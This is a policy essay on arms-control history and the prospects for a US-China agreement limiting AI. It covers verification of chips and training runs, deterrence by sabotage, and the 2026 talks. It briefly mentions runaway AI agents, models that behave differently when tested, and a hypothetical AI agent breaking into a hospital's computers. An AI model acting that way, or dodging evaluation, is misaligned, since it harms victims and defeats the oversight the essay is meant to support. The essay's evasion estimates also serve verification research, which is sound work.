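The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins for hostile purposes. It has no inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Nixon had already closed the American programme in 1969. He thought such weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so he did not expect a Soviet violation to do the United States much harm.

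The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American suspicions remained unproven for more than a decade. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Negotiators later spent years on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because it thought they would expose drug companies' secrets without catching determined cheats.

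If a round lasts one year, the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention for about fifteen rounds before anyone outside had good evidence. With Axelrod's payoffs and detection that slow, a government would need a discount factor δ above 0.95 to comply. The convention may still have discouraged other countries, and it gave a legal basis for condemning anyone caught with biological weapons, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

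The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, also deals with a mostly civilian industry. It requires its members to destroy their stocks and lets an international organisation in The Hague inspect both military sites and chemical plants. Factory owners can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, but they must then satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Vaynman and Volpe point out that armies had only a few uses for gas, so inspections revealed little about other weapons. They also note that companies in many industries had secrets to protect and lobbied for these limits on inspections.

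Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. The United States finished destroying its stocks in July 2023. The convention has a poorer record on cheating. International investigators concluded that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and in 2018 attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Inspectors are much better at confirming what a country declares than at finding small hidden stocks. Members can demand an inspection of a suspected site at short notice, but none had done so by the time the last declared stocks were destroyed.

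### New START and its expiry

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) combined tight limits with detailed inspections. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry up to 20.

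Each country could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors saw the number but not the design. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying mark, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new missile left its main factory, so the United States knew when to watch by satellite. These rules are a good example of how to detect cheating without exposing much else.

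Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, but inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation because of American support for Ukraine. American analysts then had to rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, they concluded that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. This suggests that each side can still detect a major build-up without inspectors, but not a small one.

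In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without a legal limit for the first time since 1972. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists other agreements that governments had already abandoned, including the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

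Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Trump called for a better treaty to replace New START. His officials wanted it to include Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and also wanted limits on China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks, saying the United States and Russia must make cuts first. Russia said it would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. This is the sort of unspoken arrangement Schelling and Halperin had in mind, in which retaliation is the only penalty for exceeding the limits.

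How long an agreed limit lasts depends partly on how quickly each side could break it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and double the 400 on its land-based missiles over several years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. At the extreme, both deployed arsenals could nearly double. Submarines have to return to port for loading, which gives the other side time to notice, but bombers could change the balance before the two sides had negotiated anything.

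One critic quoted by the broadcaster RFE/RL argued that the United States should not have observed the treaty's limits after 2023 unless Russia restored inspections. But leaving the treaty would not have brought the inspectors back, and American intelligence agencies could still tell that Russia was roughly within the limits.

Negotiations had still not resumed in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). William Yang of the International Crisis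 Group observed that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations that it considers unfair (quoted in Cole, 2026, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit*). New START had rested on parity between the United States and Russia, and China's rise has made it hard to agree on what parity would mean.

### The conditions for agreement

Six conditions recur in these cases. The rivals see a shared danger or cost, they are roughly equal in strength, each can detect cheating, all can tolerate whatever inspection that requires, few countries have to agree, and the agreement has enough support at home. The ratings below are rough and describe conditions when governments negotiated each agreement.

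| Case | Shared danger | Rough parity | Detectable cheating | Tolerable inspection | Few parties | Domestic support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | Only with inspectors | No | Yes | Weak in Moscow | No agreement |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Mainly cost | Fixed ratio | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, later lost in Japan | Held until 1936 |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Still in use |
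| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Still in force |
| SALT I freeze, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Held, but warheads multiplied |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes, later lost in the US | Ended in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Partly | Partly | No | None agreed | No | Weak in the Soviet military | In force, secretly broken |
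| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes | In force, with some violations |
| New START, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the early 2020s | Yes | Yes, later lost in both | Expired in 2026 |

Of the conditions for restraint, the ability to detect cheating has the best record. Wherever rivals could detect a large violation early, with or without inspectors, they kept the main limits for years. That ability was missing from the 1946 talks on atomic weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the failed talks on air forces, a missile freeze in 1964 and anti-satellite weapons. Inspection matters mainly when satellites and spies cannot detect violations.

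Arms limits should be easier to maintain among a few parties, because a country in a large group bears a smaller share of the harm it causes by cheating. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, attributes this argument to Schelling. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with more than 190 members, is an exception. Its members had less to gain from cheating, since most had no chemical weapons and the two largest owners had already decided to destroy theirs.

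Domestic support can appear suddenly as well as vanish. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. The INF Treaty fits this pattern. After Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, Soviet leaders decided that their generals objected to inspectors more to hide incompetence than to protect secrets.

Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is possible only between rivals who hardly need it, because the hostility that creates the need also prevents agreement. New START's collapse over Ukraine supports his argument. SALT I is harder to reconcile with it, because Nixon signed the agreement while American forces were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

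Nine cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. The United States took part in all of them and the Soviet Union or Russia in all but one, so much of the pattern may reflect those two countries. The ratings also rely on hindsight, and cheating is easier to call detectable after someone has detected it. The table contains only one failed negotiation. Most rivals never reach a formal proposal, and a fair test would have to include them.

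These cases are also limited as precedents because none of the agreements that held required a government to give up a weapon it expected to bring lasting dominance over its rivals. The Baruch Plan, which was never adopted, came closest, since it would have ended the American nuclear monopoly and stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

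## Whether the United States and China could agree to limit AI

A ban on superintelligence would require about as much of both governments as the Baruch Plan did, while an agreement to report accidents would require much less. Common safety tests, limits on the size of training runs and rules for military AI fall between these extremes. Some of these measures could meet the conditions that recur in earlier agreements far more easily than others.

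### Danger, parity and politics

The two governments describe some dangers in similar terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, told CNBC in September that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and hackers who don't work for any government. In November Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But a government can fear runaway agents without considering its own AI programme dangerous. Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked, a position that treats accidents as a matter for companies rather than for a treaty.

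Parity is harder to negotiate because the United States leads by some months in models and by about nine to one in computing power. Equal limits on computing power would constrain the United States far more than China, while Chinese leaders would be reluctant to sign an agreement that set the ratio at nine to one. A cap on the size of a single training run would avoid that dispute. If negotiators set it at the level of today's largest runs, it would bind American companies at once and Chinese companies only when they caught up. The drawback for Washington is that China could use the time to close the gap.

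Few countries would have to agree to limit AI. The strongest models come from the United States and China, and the most advanced chips depend on a handful of companies, especially ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

Political support is the weakest of these conditions, at least in Washington. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks that would help China catch up (ABC News' *Bessent* (2026)). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). A formal treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Trump could sign a less formal agreement without the Senate, but his successor could also drop it without the Senate's approval.

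### What outsiders could check

Most proposals for verifying an agreement start with the chips, because nobody can see from outside what a piece of software does. The hardware is easier to observe, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which run for weeks or months in large buildings and use as much electricity as a city.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Tom Reed and colleagues, lists ten ways to check whether a state is complying with an agreement. A state can use some of them, including satellite images, energy monitoring, customs records and whistleblowers, without its rival's permission. The others require inspectors or special hardware. The times in this table are rough estimates.

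| What is checked | How | When cheating would show | What could escape | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and customs records, location checks, inspections of chip plants | Months | Smuggled chips, undeclared factories | Records exist, and location software is new. Inspections are only proposed. |
| Data centres | Satellite images, visits | Often during construction, a year or more before use | Small sites, sites inside other buildings | Satellites work now. Visits are only proposed. |
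| Power use | Grid data, infrared images of waste heat | Weeks after a site starts up | Sites with their own generators | Works now, but cannot tell training from ordinary use |
| Large training runs | Records from the chips, monitoring devices on the network | Days to weeks | Runs on undeclared chips | Mostly proposed |
| Tests before release | Outside testers with access to the model | Before the public gets it | Models kept for internal use, models that behave differently in tests | Exists within some countries, not between rivals |

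A location check uses the speed of a signal to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software, which customers could choose to install.

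Inspectors who know where a chip is still need a way to check what it is being used for. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and ask the developer to prove, by repeating small parts of the training, that the log accounts for what each chip recorded. They would not need to check many chips. If a developer used 1 percent of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip from that run.

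Rival states have never tried to verify limits on AI. Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. But they noted that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. An agreement signed this winter would therefore have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, power data and trade records, which can reveal large new data centres but provide little information about what happens inside existing ones.

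### What would escape

Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many labs used from 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
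| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

The largest of these sites would be hard to hide. The middle one would fit inside a factory complex, and newer chips would finish the job several times faster. Getting 10,000 chips unnoticed also seems possible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. Such a wide range suggests that chips are poorly tracked now.

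Better algorithms would make the limit less effective over time. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after 27 months a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation training run with a tenth of the computing power, and the 10,000 hidden chips would need 29 days instead of 9.5 months. A cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and negotiators would need to agree on each cut. An agreement could restrict the publication of new methods, but inspectors could not check who knew them.

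A limit on training also does not control copies of models that already exist, including stolen ones. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a single portable drive, and anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 still has it. Such a limit does not prevent progress that comes from giving a finished model more computing time on each task or from running thousands of copies together.

If these gaps let a training run go undetected for six months, the country behind it could gain as much ground as now separates the United States and China. In Coe and Vaynman's model of secret arming, a country that would gain 6 from a successful attempt keeps to the agreement if its rival has a 19 percent chance of detecting each attempt. Superintelligence would be worth far more. If the gain is 20 and nothing else changes, the chance of detection must be 97 percent. Above about 20.6, even certain detection would not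 prevent cheating, because the small chance of finishing first outweighs the loss of the agreement.

The model's earlier figures assume that each attempt to cheat has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. If a shortage of chips cuts that chance to 2 percent, a 16 percent chance of detection is enough even when the gain is 20. This suggests that an agreement that slowed successful cheating would need much less inspection than one that left large stocks of chips in place and relied on promises about their use.

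### What inspectors would learn

A data centre shows why Vaynman and Volpe put AI in their "dead zone". The same building may train a chatbot, run a bank's software and analyse pictures for an air force, so an inspector who learned what every chip was doing would learn about all three. An adversary could also use a list of declared sites to choose targets. A Chinese inspector with full access to OpenAI would see the methods that American export rules are meant to keep from China.

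Some designs would reveal less. Shavit's method lets a developer keep the model on its own premises while inspectors check only that the log matches. Monitoring devices could report only that a cluster of chips was too loosely connected to train a large model. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory also limited what inspectors could learn.

Each side would still have to trust the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied building any. China would be just as suspicious of a location check made by an American company, and American officials would be unlikely to rely on one that Huawei designed. Engineers from both countries would probably have to build the devices together or inspect them at random before installation. This is feasible but would take years, and nobody has started work on it.

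Checks on finished models are easier to tolerate. American and British institutes were able to test Kimi K3 without asking anyone in Beijing because Moonshot had published the weights. Chinese testers have less access to closed American models. They can pay to use the public versions but cannot see what the companies run internally.

### Threatening a rival's project

Governments that distrust each other have alternatives to inspection. One can publicly promise to hold back for as long as the other does, as Kennedy did in June 1963 with nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The United States could make a similar promise about very large training runs, though it would have to rely on satellites and spies to check whether China was also holding back. A harsher alternative is to threaten the rival's project.

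Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a threat already exists. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would see a danger to their survival and sabotage the project. Each state would expect this and so would not try. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked.

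The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects, then might have insiders quietly spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply would come next, and finally missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps known in advance, build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and show each other enough of their work to avoid attacks on harmless projects. Alongside the threat of sabotage, they propose efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the American economy and chip supply.

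Threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance is attractive because neither state has to trust the other, but the threat has to be very reliable. Suppose a state gains 10 from a successful bid and loses 2 from a sabotaged one. The bid is worth making unless the rival has more than a five in six chance of detecting and stopping it.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rival states can observe each other's AI development well enough for deterrence to work. He points out that a state watching data centres could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing power, and that DeepSeek's success had already surprised people who were counting chips. It is just as worrying that a state might attack an ordinary data centre after mistaking what was inside.

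It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that AI improves a little every week, whereas a missile launch is a distinct event. The best candidate for a red line in the original proposal is the point at which AI research runs without people. Events since then support Wildeford and Delaney's objection. OpenAI has announced an automated research intern, Google DeepMind has credited Gemini's latest gains to self-improvement, and no government is known to have sabotaged either company. The line may still be some way off, but nobody has said where it is while these two leading labs have publicly moved toward it.

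Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, worry about escalation. Their *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) rejects the comparison between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatened to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack first, in peacetime, to stop a rival's AI project. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power, so Washington might not believe Beijing would carry it out. Cyber sabotage is a more credible threat, but it would probably delay a project by only months.

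Sabotage has sometimes backfired. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq responded with a larger and more secret weapons programme. A government that feared sabotage would likewise spread out and hide its AI projects, making them harder for inspectors to find.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They have a point, because the temptation to sabotage a rival exists whether or not anyone endorses it, and governments would be safer if they discussed it. But to produce restraint by itself, MAIM would require better intelligence and clearer red lines than either government has, as would a treaty.

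### Plan A

Some researchers want a much longer and stricter slowdown than companies have discussed. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI, set out four plans for different levels of political will. Plan A assumes enough political will for a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and slows development for perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. In Plan B, the American government protects its companies' lead and uses one to three years of it for safety. Plan C relies on a leading company giving up a lead of some months, and Plan D relies on a few worried employees at a company that mostly does not share their concern.

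The AI Futures Project, known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also calls its 2026 proposal "Plan A". In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China make a treaty under which both replace their AI chips with new ones that show any tampering and run only AI that the treaty permits. Each country then has to trust the chips instead of the other's word. The swap takes place only after AI has become far more capable than people.

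A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, shows what a strict agreement would require today. Aaron Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and put runs above 10²² under supervision. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered and monitored site. That threshold fits the cap, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

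These limits deal with hidden sites much better than a cap at today's frontier would. But companies routinely train models above the proposed cap, so the treaty would stop most of the industry's current work, and its inspectors would need to know about clusters small enough to fit in an office. A government would accept that only if it thought superintelligence was close and likely to escape control. Greenblatt's Plan B requires less agreement between the countries, but it depends on the United States having a lead it can use up, which is one argument for restricting China's chips.

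### Export controls on chips and AI

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have got around part of the restriction by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this by requiring exporters to get licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Bessent said on November 20 that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip that Chinese companies could buy with a licence (quoted in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In early December, Congress was considering tighter limits.

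The controls seem to slow China down. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely. The report cited unnamed sources, and a Chinese company may have reasons to exaggerate the harm. Still, a delay that long would give the United States more room to slow its own companies, if it wanted to.

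It is more doubtful that the controls give the United States bargaining power. A government can trade away a restriction only if it is willing to lift it and the rival wants it lifted. Washington kept chip controls out of the September talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China has also ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributed to its efforts to build its own chips. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", so the United States may have leverage for some time. But the longer the restrictions last, the more reason China has to do without American chips.

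Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among commentators in China in July that further US export curbs would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. In November the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) called it contradictory for the United States to promote cooperation on AI while limiting high-technology exports to China. State media would say this whatever the effect of the controls, but the low orders for H200s also suggest that the controls are pushing Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

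Richardson's equations help to separate the effects. Controls raise China's cost of AI (*b*), which calms the race, but probably also strengthen its reaction to the United States (*l*), which intensifies the race. Suppose *k* = *l* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 1.1, so that the race is just stable. If controls raise *b* to 1.4 and *l* to 1.2, the race is calmer than before, because *ab* is 1.54 and *kl* is only 1.2. If *l* rises to 1.6 instead, the race escalates without limit. Controls help only if they raise China's costs by a larger proportion than they strengthen its reaction. Nobody has measured either effect, and the stronger reaction may take years to show.

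China proposed controls of its own on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect. The draft would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

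The draft may have been a response to the previous four years, but not to the American rule, which came a month later. The draft could also make an agreement easier. China has had few legal means of stopping a company from giving away a model that helps hackers, and a licensing system would provide one. If both governments want to keep such models from criminals, each could ask the other to use its export rules for that purpose.

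Export controls have a mixed effect on verification. As long as Chinese labs use chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes, the United States can estimate roughly how many they have. If China made its own chips, they would be much harder to count.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin talks between their governments about AI (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Officials had met once before, in Geneva in 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at that meeting, but the Treasury took charge this time. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* contrasts the American focus on national security in the earlier talks with China's wish to steady the whole relationship.

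On September 20 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks. Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24.

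The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published them through Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American wording here comes from the reports by Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

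| | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

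The two versions match closely except in the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, but Chinese officials still called it artificial intelligence. So the dialogue's American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense of AI far beyond human ability.

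China's Ministry of Commerce wrote in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), its account of the September talks, that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue as part of the regular trade consultations and that the next round would take place by the end of November. Neither government defined what counts as an incident. An American AI agent breaking into a Chinese hospital's computers presumably would, but a laboratory accident that harmed nobody abroad might not. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

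In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about their differences. Bessent went further than the September text by naming something specific to exchange, but he still did not name anything to limit.

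Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions. They took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. The meeting lasted about an hour and was warm, but it did not resolve the dispute over chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Only the American side has reported the meeting's main result for AI. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first promise would cover every drone that picks its own target, but the second might cover only the decision to begin an operation. In its account of the meeting, Xinhua reported Xi's call for human control of AI but mentioned no military agreement.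 More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

If China confirms Bessent's account, the pledge would extend the one that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. Checking compliance would be nearly impossible, because a drone with a human operator looks the same as one without. The pledge might also change little, since Amodei said people already made the final decisions in the American strikes on Iran.

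The second round of the dialogue is less well documented. Bessent had said in September that officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and the incident channel. Neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's interview after the summit describes such a meeting. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next round as due that month. Neither government had announced a working incident channel with agreed rules for its use.

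Apart from the reported military pledge, everything the two governments agreed to in 2026 concerns the exchange of information. A communication channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, much as the 1963 hotline was meant to prevent misunderstandings in a nuclear crisis. Sharing test methods could show both governments the same evidence of danger, which matters because disagreement about the danger is one reason pauses fail in models of AI races. But the talks do not require any company in either country to train a smaller model, wait longer or run another test.

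### Whether limits will follow

Those who expect more from the talks mostly think small agreements make larger ones possible. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, called the notification mechanism a precedent that other countries may follow. He also thinks the two sides may start with something easy, such as farm trade, to build trust before they deal with AI and chips. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, acknowledge that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement but argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposed that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

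Abiri's proposal is probably the most promising way to move from discussing limits to setting them. Each government could require its own companies to run certain tests and hold back any model that failed. Neither would have to admit the other's inspectors, and each could test the other's public models to see whether the rules were working. Because the rules would apply to both countries' companies, neither country would fall far behind in the race by following them. But the rules would miss models that a company never released, and the danger of self-improving AI would first appear in those models.

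The sceptics doubt an agreement for different reasons. Bessent said in September that a pause was impossible because China would not pause, and in November that American labs had to keep their lead to defend against Chinese models that hackers were using. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign and cheat. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators in China claimed that Washington wanted to talk only because it feared losing. These beliefs reinforce one another because each side treats the other's offers as tactics. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took a middle view in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that readers should not count them out either.

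The sceptics seem right that the two countries are unlikely to agree to cap frontier training in the next year or so. The American president opposes a cap, the tools to check what happens inside data centres are mostly unbuilt, and a country that cheated might expect to gain more than any penalty could take away. A shared rule on testing, or on keeping the weights of the most dangerous models private, meets more of the conditions for restraint. A serious accident or a new president could change the politics quickly, but the missing monitoring tools would still have to be built, which is a good reason to build them before either government has decided to use them.

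A dispute over tariffs could end the AI dialogue, because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and the current trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the détente. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
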